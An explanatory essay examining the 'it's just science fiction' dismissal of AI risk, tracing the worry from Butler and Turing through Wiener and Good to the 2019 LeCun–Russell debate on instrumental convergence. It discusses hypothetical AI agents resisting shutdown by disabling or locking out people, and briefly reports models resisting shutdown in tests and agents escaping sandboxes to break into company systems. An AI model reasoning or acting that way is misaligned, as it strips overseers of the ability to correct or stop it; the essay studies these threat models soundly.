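# Dismissing AI Risk as Science Fiction, and the Absurdity Heuristic

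## What people mean when they call AI risk science fiction

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued about it for decades, but most people first encountered the idea in films, so a common reply to the warnings is that they are science fiction. The science-fiction dismissal is the inference that a scenario is improbable because it resembles fiction.

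The exchange was in the news again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Franzen (2026) recounts in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) granted that AI carries many real risks but wrote of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". The summary line of *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2026), a column on the conservative American news site The Patriot Post, reads in part: "we are not living in the plot of The Terminator".

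### The films and the warnings

Two films come up more than any others. In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter. Two astronauts begin to doubt its reliability and plan to disconnect it. HAL discovers the plan and kills everyone on board except one man, who shuts it down. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun call the killings "an act of self-preservation" in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), Skynet, a computer network that controls American defences, becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war. Its machines hunt the survivors, and it sends one machine, a robot in human skin, back in time to kill the mother of the man who will lead the resistance.

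Both films show a machine with a mind of its own that turns on people. The people who warn of catastrophic AI risk usually make a plainer argument, about a system that pursues some goal and is much better than people at finding ways to reach it. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power and influence, and hard to reach once somebody has switched the system off. So a capable system has reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, whatever its goal is. If that goal differs from what the developers intended, which researchers call misalignment, people are in the system's way or own things it could use.

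Nothing in this chain requires the AI to hate people. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a long survey of objections, cites a well-known line by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the danger, that the AI neither loves you nor hates you, but you are made of atoms it can use for something else. The survey also reproduces an exchange in which Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, argued that wiping out humanity would take aggression, an emotion that computers lack. The mathematician Olle Häggström replied that a heat-seeking missile steers towards a warm vehicle without any aggression.

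The warnings also do not require an AI to be conscious or to have a body. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, an earlier and shorter survey with the same title, replies that the danger comes from what a system does, whether or not it is conscious. He adds that a program without a body can still use an internet connection to hire people, spend digital currency and order synthetic DNA. These replies show only that the warnings do not depend on the most film-like details. Whether real systems would come to seek resources and resist shutdown is a separate question. LeCun, for one, thinks they would not unless somebody built those drives into them.

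### The argument and its missing premise

Written out in full, the science-fiction dismissal looks like this:

1. A takeover or extinction by AI resembles the plots of films such as *The Terminator*.
2. Scenarios that resemble such plots are improbable.
3. Therefore a takeover or extinction by AI is improbable.

Critics normally state the first premise and let the listener draw the conclusion. That premise is at least partly true, since HAL is a computer that resists disconnection, and an advocate has little to gain by denying it. But the conclusion also depends on the second premise, which hardly anyone states.

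If that second line means that nothing in science fiction ever happens, it is false, and The Patriot Post concedes as much in the same summary line by allowing that science fiction can be prescient. A more defensible version is that learning that a scenario resembles a film should lower our estimate of its probability, whatever that estimate was before. But that claim may be too weak to dismiss the risk. Hubinger said only that the chance of extinction is above one in ten, and someone can believe that while also thinking that extinction will probably not happen. To conclude that nobody need worry, a critic has to show that extinction is much less likely than merely "improbable".

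Even the modest version of the objection needs a reason to support it. People who call AI risk science fiction have had at least three different reasons in mind, and the strength of the objection depends on which one they mean.

### Origin

Sometimes the complaint is about where the belief came from. In 2023 the cryptographer Matthew Green divided the AI safety community into people with addressable concerns about biased content and people who "saw Terminator too many times". Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy record a harsher version from the AI researcher Eray Özkural, who said that the groups studying AI risk mistake science fiction films for reality. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball instead says that the AI industry itself has imposed the story of extinction on everyone else.

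Suppose the charge is true of some particular person. Her conviction is then no evidence about AI, and we should set it aside, but doing so gives us no evidence against the risk. Someone who learned from a detective novel that arsenic is poisonous has a true belief from a poor source. The same reasoning applies to Ball's version, except that a commercial motive is a reason to check the industry's statements with extra care. A critic who wants to infer from the belief's origin that the risk is improbable would have to show that the case for the risk has no support apart from the films or the marketing.

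There is also an innocent explanation for the references to films. In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner discusses Green's remark and attributes the analogies to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging a thing by whatever examples come to mind most easily. Human history offers very few examples of a new technology that threatened everybody, so people use fictional ones. Experts do this too. Drezner notes that the investor Ian Hogarth, in a *Financial Times* essay warning about "God-like" AI, drew on both research into dangerous viruses and *Jurassic Park*. The heuristic explains why people mention films, but not how far films shape what they believe. Drezner adds that research suggests people do not process fiction and non-fiction in fundamentally different ways, a finding that should trouble both camps.

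### Resemblance

More often, people treat the scenario as fiction because it resembles fiction, without making any claim about where the idea came from. The blogger Curtis Yarvin, whom Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, wrote that the idea of an AI capturing the world by hacking is "strictly out of comic books". He could object to the idea in this way without supposing that anyone had got it from a comic book.

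In psychology, a heuristic is a mental shortcut that takes little effort and is often right. It becomes a bias where it errs in a predictable direction. In the early 1970s, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the representativeness heuristic, which is judging how probable something is by how closely it resembles a typical case.

Suppose you meet a man two metres tall at a party and have to guess whether he is a professional basketball player or an office worker. He looks like a basketball player. But if the city has 20 professional players and 500,000 office workers, and one office worker in a thousand is that tall, then there are 500 very tall office workers and at most 20 very tall players. He is at least 25 times as likely to be an office worker. The shortcut of judging by resemblance goes wrong because it leaves out how many people of each kind there are.

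Judging a claim by what it resembles often works. If an unknown bank official emails to offer you a share of a dormant fortune, you are right to delete the message just because it looks like a fraud, since messages of this type have turned out to be frauds again and again.

An AI catastrophe in which a machine outwits its makers resembles many film plots and very few news reports from the past century. A listener who judges likelihood by resemblance will find the scenario equally unreal whether it is impossible or merely new. The closely related absurdity heuristic is judging a claim improbable because it conflicts with one's sense of what is typical. The listener needs to ask how often true warnings about a new technology sound unreal compared with false ones, which statisticians would express as a likelihood ratio. Matthew Graves of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted in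 the same survey, says that an accurate forecast at the dawn of the Industrial Revolution would have had to include a few extreme-sounding predictions, which is one reason to think that true warnings sometimes sound unreal.

### Selection

A third reason is much better, though less common in newspaper columns. Storytellers choose events for their drama. A film needs a villain with a motive, a fight that either side might win and a hero who arrives in time. Real events seldom combine all of these, so if a forecast does, someone probably included them because they make a good story. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the tendency to overrate such forecasts good-story bias.

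This gives the missing premise some support, but only for some versions of AI risk. It counts against a long war between people and robots that ends in a last-minute human victory. It has little bearing on versions that would make a dull film, such as one in which people hand over decisions for years and then cannot take them back, or one in which the machine wins before anyone notices a contest. Drama by itself also doesn't make an event rare, since studios make films about earthquakes, shipwrecks and wars.

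Developed further, the selection argument depends on how many steps a disaster requires. This was Shermer's central point: Yampolskiy quotes him as saying that doomsday scenarios involve "a long sequence of if-then contingencies", and a failure at any point stops the disaster. The arithmetic is sound. If a scenario needs ten things to happen, and each has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the whole has a chance of about 11 per cent. One reply draws on Yampolskiy's view, in his survey, that there are endlessly many routes to a dangerous AI, through errors in design, in training data or in the aims a developer sets, and through deliberate malice. Ten independent routes with a 2 per cent chance each give a chance of about 18 per cent that at least one of them occurs. Both sets of numbers are invented for illustration, but they show that the disagreement is about whether catastrophe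 needs many things to go wrong together or only one of many. The two sides are then discussing threat models, that is, step-by-step accounts of how a harm would come about, and it no longer matters whether the scenarios resemble fiction.

### "No such technology exists yet"

People also use "science fiction" to mean that nobody has built the thing. In 2019 Robert Atkinson, the head of a technology policy institute in Washington, wrote that computers able to fully mimic the human brain were, for the near future, "only going to be found in scripts in Hollywood". This is a claim about the state of engineering and doesn't rely on a resemblance to fiction. Unlike the three readings above, it can be true one year and false a few years later.

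Much of what people once called science fiction, including autonomous and inventive software, now exists. By late 2026, commercially available AI systems plan and carry out software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they act on live computer networks without someone approving each step. AI has also found proofs that had eluded mathematicians for decades, which refutes an old objection in Yampolskiy's list, that a machine cannot originate anything.

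Part of the science fiction charge still holds. No developer has produced a system that outperforms people at every kind of work, and no AI has taken and kept control of anything on the scale of a country. Critics are right that Skynet does not exist, but they can no longer assume from this that it is far away. Franzen reports a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Amodei may well be wrong, and Franzen himself worries more about people who use AI to hurt other people, but the dispute is now over months rather than centuries. Yampolskiy adds that even a long wait would be less comforting than it sounds, because the methods for making such a system safe might take longer to develop than the system.

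### How common the objection is

The two surveys give a rough idea of how often critics bring up the films, but neither counts how many critics use each objection. Both also come from people who think the risk is serious and want to answer the sceptics, so neither is a neutral sample.

Yampolskiy opens with a list of more than thirty dismissive labels from the literature, including "alarmism", "magical thinking" and "technopanic". Only two of them, "Terminator-like fantasies" and "Frankenstein complex", name a work of fiction. He then sorts 35 objections into six groups. Most of the objections are about priorities or technical matters, such as the claims that the danger is too far off, that we can always turn the machine off, or that superintelligence (a mind far beyond the human level) is impossible. "AI risk is science fiction" appears only near the end, in a list of 25 further objections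 that he might analyse another time.

Two years later, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy do include the objection, and they call the arguments that AI risk is "mere science fiction" numerous. Three of the 139 entries in their bibliography, about 2 per cent, have the Terminator or Skynet in the title. That surely undercounts the sentiment, since a critic can invoke a film without naming it in a headline. On this evidence, the label is familiar and appears beside the more technical objections, but seldom replaces them. The surveys cannot show how often it is what persuades people.

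Yampolskiy suspects that people dismiss AI risk as science fiction by association rather than by argument. He thinks it likely that many AI researchers suffer from "Terminator-aversion", so that any mention of AI risk makes them think of Hollywood and pseudoscience, but he offers no measurement of this. He also passes on advice from research into how to explain AI risk to general audiences, which is to leave out science-fiction stories unless the gain in attention will outweigh the loss of credibility.

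## HAL 9000 and whether the worry came from the films

The complaint that critics mistake a warning for a story is older than the computer. H. G. Wells ended his 1897 essay *The Extinction of Man* by predicting that if "some poor story-writing man" put the "sober probability" of human extinction into a tale, every reviewer in London would call the theme "the utterly impossible".

Wells argued from the fossil record that dominant animals had repeatedly vanished, usually without leaving descendants, and he saw no scientific reason why people should be an exception. He then offered four ways it might happen: giant land crabs, man-eating octopuses, an unstoppable spread of ants, and a new disease that kills everyone instead of a third of the population. None of the four involves machines. The reviewers would have been right to dismiss the octopuses, but not the disease. Wells called the octopuses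 "a possibility, if perhaps a remote one" a few paragraphs before describing all four threats as a sober probability. A reviewer who dismissed all four because they sounded like stories would have had no way to tell the plausible threats from the implausible ones.

In Wells's account, the fossils came before the tale. The origin version of the science-fiction dismissal reverses that order: the story came first, and people then mistook it for a danger. We can check this historical claim.

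In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, a 2019 lecture at Gresham College in London, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks argued that science fiction had helped to motivate Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about the dangers of machines far cleverer than people. Bostrom predicts that an AI might cooperate while it is weak and strike without warning once it is strong. Wilks conceded that this passage mentions no science fiction, but he found it hard not to see HAL 9000 behind it. HAL, too, was the only one of its kind, was good at everything and had a fixed goal unknown to the humans on board.

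This is evidence of a likeness, which can also arise when two works draw on the same earlier source. Wilks names two possible sources in his opening lines, where he traces the idea of superintelligence to Alan Turing in 1951 and I. J. Good in 1965, both before HAL appeared on screen. Most of his other objections (why should such a machine's goals stay fixed, and why should there be only one such machine?) do not depend on where Bostrom got the idea.

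### Butler and Turing

An older work of fiction is, however, part of the worry's history. According to Taylor and Dorin, Samuel Butler, a young Englishman, read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived in New Zealand in 1859. On 13 June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper, *The Press*, printed his article "Darwin among the Machines" under a pseudonym. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of research on human extinction, identify it as the first mention of a catastrophe caused by autonomous machines. Butler rewrote the article twice, and it grew into three chapters of his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a traveller translates a treatise from an imaginary country.

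The treatise, *The Book of the Machines*, warns about how fast machines are changing, not about any machine that already exists. It supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years, notes how far machines have come in the last thousand, and asks what they will become in another twenty million. It expects human abilities to grow far more slowly. Some people expect man's moral influence to keep the machines in order, but the writer would not put much trust in "the moral sense of any machine". He wants the most advanced ones destroyed while they are still harmless.

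It is hard to say how seriously Butler meant this. In the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, he regretted that reviewers had taken the chapters as an attempt to laugh at Darwin, whom he admired. He called them an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" and said they were aimed at a different book, which he declined to name. By his own account, the reasoning was deliberately faulty, so the chapters should not be taken as proof that machines are dangerous.

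Turing, one of the founders of computer science, knew the novel well. His mother remembered it as a favourite of his late teens and thought it had "possibly set him to think" about building an intelligent machine. This is the best evidence from the early history that the worry came from fiction, but her remark is about his wish to build such machines, not any fear of them.

In a 1951 talk called "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", Turing assumed for the sake of argument that intelligent machines were possible and asked what would follow. He said that machine thinking, once started, would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect them to "take control" eventually, and he referred his listeners to *Erewhon*. Scholars still disagree about how much he was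 joking. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, called such passages "comic-strip stuff" in 2004.

Turing's reasons for expecting machines to overtake us do not depend on the plot of Butler's *Erewhon*, though he refers to the novel. But his argument has a gap at the point where he mentions it, because he gives no reason why machines that are cleverer than people would end up controlling them. Clever people do not usually end up governing everyone else. In another broadcast of the same year, which Wilks quotes, Turing imagined people keeping the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", and concluded only that we should feel greatly humbled.

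### Wiener's wishes

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, filled in part of that missing step. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) complained that people dismissed Butler's prediction because they assumed a machine could produce only what someone had put into it. He countered that programs that learned to play checkers could outplay their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He noted that the machines of Butler's day had been far less hazardous because they supplied only power and did no thinking.

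A machine could escape our control by being faster than we are, even if it is no cleverer. We control a machine by watching what it does and correcting it. If it acts faster than we can follow, we may not learn that we should have switched it off until it is too late. Wiener compared us to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because he gets no signal that he is falling.

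Wiener used stories about magic to explain what might go wrong in the meantime. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" a boy orders a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns because he cannot make it stop. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" a man wishes for £200 and receives it from a factory as payment for his son's death in its machinery. In both stories the magic delivers what the person asked for, which is not what he wanted.

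Wiener made the same point as the enchanted broom story with a bottle factory, so his argument does not rest on a fable. If the owner programs the factory for maximum output, he may be bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles that nobody will buy, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also considered a machine trained for nuclear war. Its programmers would have to use war games because they could not train it on real nuclear wars, and if the scoring rules leave out something the country cares about, the machine may win on points in a war that the nation does not survive. In both examples the instructions are incomplete and nobody can step in quickly enough. Wiener therefore advised making quite sure that the purpose we put into a machine is "the purpose which we really desire".

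The argument doesn't depend on the tales, but it has limits. In the bottle factory example, the machine ruins only one man. To endanger everybody, a machine would have to control something on the scale of an arsenal or be able to acquire that kind of power for itself. Wiener's article establishes only that giving a machine such control would be reckless, not that a machine could acquire it.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

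I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, raised the possibility of extinction before Wiener's article appeared. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), he wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then follow. The result could be a utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem, so he thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

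His better-known version is "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", published in 1965. A blog post, flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, reproduces its central passage along with Good's note that the paper grew out of talks in October 1962 and January 1963. The reasoning runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
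2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could do the same in their turn, and human intelligence would be "left far behind".

Good wrote that people would never have to invent anything again after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided it was "docile enough" to tell us how to control it. He remarked that this point was seldom made outside science fiction, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

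No step in the list relies on a novel, although that remark does concede that novelists reached the idea first, or at least more often. A sceptic could read it as an admission that the worry came from fiction. But the third step follows from the first two, and someone who had never read a story could check it. The fourth is the doubtful one, because it assumes that designers improve at least as fast as better designs become harder to find. Wilks makes a related objection, that large gains in processing speed had not by themselves made AI any better.

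Good saw promise as well as danger in ultra-intelligent machines. His paper begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted that forecast in his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Vinge suspected that science-fiction writers may have been the first to feel the impact of the idea, which would mean that they were responding to it as well as spreading it.

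### How Kubrick got his computer

*2001: A Space Odyssey* was released in 1968, 17 years after Turing's talk and nine years after Good wrote of extermination, so it could not have given either man the idea. Kubrick did draw on their field for the film. The BFI's *Stanley Kubrick seeks 'mad computer expert'* reproduces a memo of 22 September 1965 in which he asked a colleague to find someone to "advise on dialogue and jargon" for the computer scenes, preferably someone who thought about the future. He wondered whether IBM could lend him an expert, and the company did advise on details of HAL.

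The Telegraph's obituary *Professor Jack Good* credits Good with advising Kubrick on the film's "computer with a mind of its own". His specific advice is less clear. Archivists at Virginia Tech, the university where Good spent his later career, confirm that he was a consultant but write only that HAL "presumably owed much" to his mind. Neither account credits Good, who proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion, with planning HAL's rebellion.

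Marvin Minsky helped found the field of AI. David Stork, who knew him and made a documentary about HAL, thinks only Kubrick and his co-writer, Arthur C. Clarke, had more influence on how the film portrayed computing. Minsky described a more modest role in an interview for Web of Stories, an archive of filmed reminiscences. He said Kubrick would not tell him the plot, so he knew little about HAL except that the film would contain an intelligent machine. He did sketch the mechanical hands of the ship's small module on the back of an envelope, and he recalled that Kubrick built exactly those. The work took about three days.

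Minsky also gave advice about talking computers. In *Advising Stanley Kubrick on "2001: A Space Odyssey"*, he recalled doubting that such machines would understand very well what they were saying. In the film, however, HAL understands every word and even reads lips.

### The genetic fallacy and its exception

The genetic fallacy is judging whether a belief is true solely by where it came from. Philosophers of science distinguish how someone arrives at an idea from what justifies it. Beard and Torres trace the theme of scientists harnessing nature for unprecedented destruction to another work by Wells, his novel *The World Set Free* (1914), which includes atomic bombs. Someone who had met the idea of such bombs in a novel, and in 1940 rejected it for that reason, would have been wrong about whether they were possible.

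A critic who traces someone's worry about AI to a film is not always committing a fallacy. Suppose a woman puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent, watches *2001*, and leaves the cinema believing it is 10 per cent, having learned nothing else. Kubrick would have filmed the same murders whether or not real computers were ever going to be dangerous, so the film has a likelihood ratio of about one and gives her no good reason to change her estimate. Once she sees that only the film moved her, she should go back to 1 per cent. The critic is right to tell her so, but has no grounds for asking her to go lower.

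There is no good evidence that the film passed on the opinion of the experts behind it, Good and Minsky. Minsky did not know the story, and too little is known about Good's contribution to draw a conclusion from it. If either had told Kubrick that intelligent computers would probably turn on their crews, the audience would have been receiving expert testimony at second hand, which would be some evidence for the worry.

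The exception covers fewer of the people who study the subject than one might expect. Beard and Torres do write that early exposure to speculative fiction has been "a strong personal influence" on many of the field's scholars, though they give no figures. Someone may have become an astronomer because she read about space travel as a child, but that doesn't make her measurements less accurate. Fiction might still affect which threat models researchers think of first, but a critic would have to show this for the particular model in dispute.

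Turing's talk is a mixed case, and such cases are probably common. His reasons for expecting machines to overtake us don't depend on *Erewhon*, but he offers only a reference to the novel for his further claim that they would take control. A sceptic can reasonably reject that claim until someone gives a reason for it, and can do so without mentioning the novel.

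## "Don't Fear the Terminator": a dismissal with an argument behind it

Turing gave no reason why machines that outthink people would go on to control them. In a 2019 Scientific American essay, "Don't Fear the Terminator", the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, argued that such machines would not want to. LeCun had recently shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks. Most of the essay is about evolution, though it looks like a plain case of the science-fiction dismissal because it has one film in its title and describes two in its second paragraph.

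### The argument step by step

The essay makes six claims:

1. In science fiction, a sufficiently intelligent computer does whatever it must to survive, which usually includes taking control of people.
2. The fear behind these stories confuses intelligence with a drive to dominate.
3. The two go together in humans because we evolved as social and often violent primates, among whom intelligence helped individuals to gain status and have offspring.
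4. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they have no survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals we set.
5. An accidental AI takeover is therefore very unlikely.
6. Worrying about one distracts people from likelier harms.

Only the first claim is about films. The other five would be just as strong or weak without them, and Zador and LeCun never argue that a takeover is improbable because the idea is popular in Hollywood. Their evidence comes from animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Orangutans are highly intelligent and mostly live alone. Zador and LeCun conclude that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

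The films still determine which worry the essay answers. It starts from HAL, which kills to save itself, so it tries to show that real machines will lack a survival instinct. Some people probably do make the mistake described in the second claim. But Wiener's bottle factory ruined its owner without any urge to dominate him. If intelligence can lead to a seizure of control by some other route, the third and fourth claims can both be true while the fifth is false.

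The sixth claim, that fear of a takeover distracts from likelier harms, needs more support. The essay lists those harms as AI weapons, growing inequality and lost jobs, citing a prediction that AI may eventually displace 47 per cent of American jobs. They deserve attention, but that doesn't make a takeover any less probable, and the essay offers no evidence that worrying about a takeover leads people to neglect them.

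### The coffee robot

Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, had described another route in 2008. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces it to the example of a chess robot. A robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it plays no chess once someone turns it off. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) takes the example further. If the robot expects its builder to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill him, and its chess goal includes nothing against murder.

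Researchers call the general idea instrumental convergence. As Bostrom defines it, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same things, such as money or staying switched on, because these would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

When LeCun shared the essay on Facebook, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, replied with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The robot's best plan then includes pressing the button. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange.

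Some invented numbers show why. Suppose the robot scores 1 point if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the person switches it off on the way. If it leaves the person alone, its expected score is 0.9. If it disables the person first, its expected score is 1, so a machine built to get the highest expected score will disable the person. Cutting the chance of a shutdown to one in a thousand doesn't change the robot's choice, because 0.999 is still less than 1.

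The robot in this example has no survival instinct and resists shutdown anyway, so Russell could accept everything Zador and LeCun wrote about primates. He could also accept that intelligence can serve any goal. His argument depends on this, because it means that making a machine more intelligent will not by itself make it care about the person with the switch.

### What LeCun and Zador answered

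LeCun replied that he understood the argument but that it mattered only in a "fantasy world" where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". In the example, the designers could subtract half a point for attacking anyone or tampering with the switch. Disabling the person would then score 0.5, so the robot would do better to leave the person alone and risk being switched off, for an expected score of 0.9. LeCun said that leaving out such penalties would be like building cars without brakes.

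He also argued that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, and that engineers could add new terms to its objective when they saw unexpected bad behaviour. Any machine could be physically attacked, he added, and a second machine designed only to stop the first would beat it if the two had similar computing power.

Zador doubted that attacking people was the robot's best plan, since they fight back. If an attack has a 30 per cent chance of failing and getting the robot switched off, it scores 0.7, which is worse than doing nothing. He added that an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone either, because it could put a force field around its off switch. Russell pointed out that researchers want to avoid that outcome too. A robot that nobody can switch off may be harmless while it fetches coffee, but nobody can correct it if it does something worse.

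Russell's main objection to the safeguards was that designers cannot list everything that matters. Under the half-point penalty, the robot loses nothing by locking the kitchen door behind it, which keeps people away from the switch without anyone touching it. His real example came from Facebook, LeCun's employer. LeCun had mentioned that the company stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell took this as evidence that competent engineers had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system, while LeCun took it as evidence that companies notice and correct such mistakes. The example leaves open whether a far more capable system would allow time for the correction.

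Bengio, who moderated, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. Two people could therefore agree on the probability and still disagree about whether to worry. Bengio's figure was only illustrative, but with eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths.

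Nobody in the exchange treated a resemblance to films as evidence. Bengio mentioned "terminator scenarios" only to say that the discussion was about something different. LeCun said that until somebody had a hint of a design for an autonomous machine with real intelligence, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". This complaint was reasonable in 2019, when he could say that essentially no AI system was autonomous. It has less force now that companies sell systems that carry out long projects on their own.

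### From useful to catastrophic

Philosophers have since found gaps in the coffee argument that don't involve safeguards. One objection is that a program's goal has no meaning outside the set of moves its designers gave it. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that a chess program with more computing power searches further through chess positions, and that it makes no sense to expect the program to search for ways to avoid being unplugged. This is right about ordinary chess programs, but it's less reassuring about a system that can write and run any code on an internet-connected computer, because the moves available to that system include many that affect its own off switch.

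David Thorstad's objection applies to those systems too. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), he separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue power.
- They will probably pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future.

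The coffee robot supports the first claim, but a forecast of catastrophe depends on the last. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Russell's robot attacks people because it has only one goal, and an agent with several goals might give up some coffee for the sake of the others.

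Thorstad also doubts that capable systems would misunderstand their goals as badly as the examples suggest. Russell imagined a machine that gives everyone tumours to test cancer drugs faster. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was already far from the best model, whether it would do this if its sole aim were to cure cancer quickly, and it refused on moral grounds. This is good evidence that the model could recognise what people would object to, but weaker evidence about what a model would do, since other models have resisted shutdown or replacement in tests.

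A second paper of his, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), adds that the argument has to hold in situations where letting the machine continue would cause a catastrophe. A general wish to stay on is not enough, because a catastrophe would defeat many of the goals a machine might have, such as running a profitable airline, which requires passengers.

Other philosophers have tried to work out how much the argument can predict. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, represents ignorance about an agent's goals by picking them at random. Suppose a machine could bring about any one of ten outcomes. Being switched off leads to one of them, and staying on lets it choose among the other nine. If each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, it will prefer to stay on nine times out of ten. Tarsney concludes that there is "an element of truth" in the idea that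 power is useful for almost any goal. But without knowing an agent's goals, we often cannot say which of two options, such as more money or more information, gives it more power, and then the idea predicts nothing. He thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of getting near-absolute power. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also starts from randomly chosen desires and finds biases towards some kinds of choice, such as those that leave less to chance and those that protect the agent's existing desires, though a bias can be much weaker than a strong tendency to seize control.

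Developers train systems to behave in ways people want rather than choosing goals at random, and the argument can't show how well that training works. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, the AI researcher Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout) makes the related complaint that both sides of the 2019 exchange should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is a system's best strategy, or that a system learns to seek it.

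### LeCun in 2025 and 2026

LeCun's conclusion has not changed, but more of his case now rests on engineering. In August 2025 he described a design he had advocated for years, in which a system can act only to achieve specified goals and within fixed guardrails. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, the guardrails would include empathy, subservience to humans, and simple rules such as not running people over, and would serve as the machine's equivalent of instincts. In 2019 he and Zador found it reassuring that machines have no instincts. The two positions are compatible, since a machine could lack a drive to dominate and still need a built-in reason to defer to us. But we can infer little from a proposed design about the systems companies already sell, unless they use it.

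In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun said he had no doubt that machines would eventually match humans in every domain. He compared future AI systems to research assistants who might be better scientists than the person directing them, and said "we will still be their boss".

In the autumn of 2026, after AI agents had broken into real companies' systems, Yann LeCun told a reporter that he had "zero concerns" about the incidents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blamed the sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained the agents, calling them leaky and "horribly designed".

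LeCun may be right about what caused the break-ins and right that better design would have prevented them. But in 2019 he told Russell that only very incompetent people would build a powerful machine without proper safeguards. If leading laboratories now design their safeguards horribly, he has less reason to assume that the builders of much more capable machines will be competent. An agent that does what it was asked, by means nobody wanted, is also close to what Russell was describing. The break-ins were far smaller than a takeover, so they don't refute LeCun's view that a takeover is very unlikely.

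On 12 October 2026, Yann LeCun told an audience in Seoul that AI taking over the world was only science fiction. According to Park (2026), in the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, he gave three reasons: current AI is not clever enough to control humanity, developers can train language models not to give dangerous answers, and AI improves gradually in many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and rule us. LeCun himself expects the first reason to stop being true one day. The claim about gradual progress is more important, because if he's right, people will see weaker versions of a problem before they meet a dangerous one, though they would still have to act on what they saw.

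### Shermer and Torres

Michael Shermer and Émile Torres, who co-wrote the history of extinction research that traced the worry to Butler, had debated many of the same points in 2017. Shermer's *Why Artificial Intelligence is Not an Existential Threat* (2017), published in his magazine *Skeptic*, grants that current fears about AI go beyond Frankenstein's monster and Skynet, but calls them "permutations on one of the oldest myths in history", the story of people who play God with technology and lose control of it. He lists them alongside earlier alarms about overpopulation, asteroid strikes and nanotechnology.

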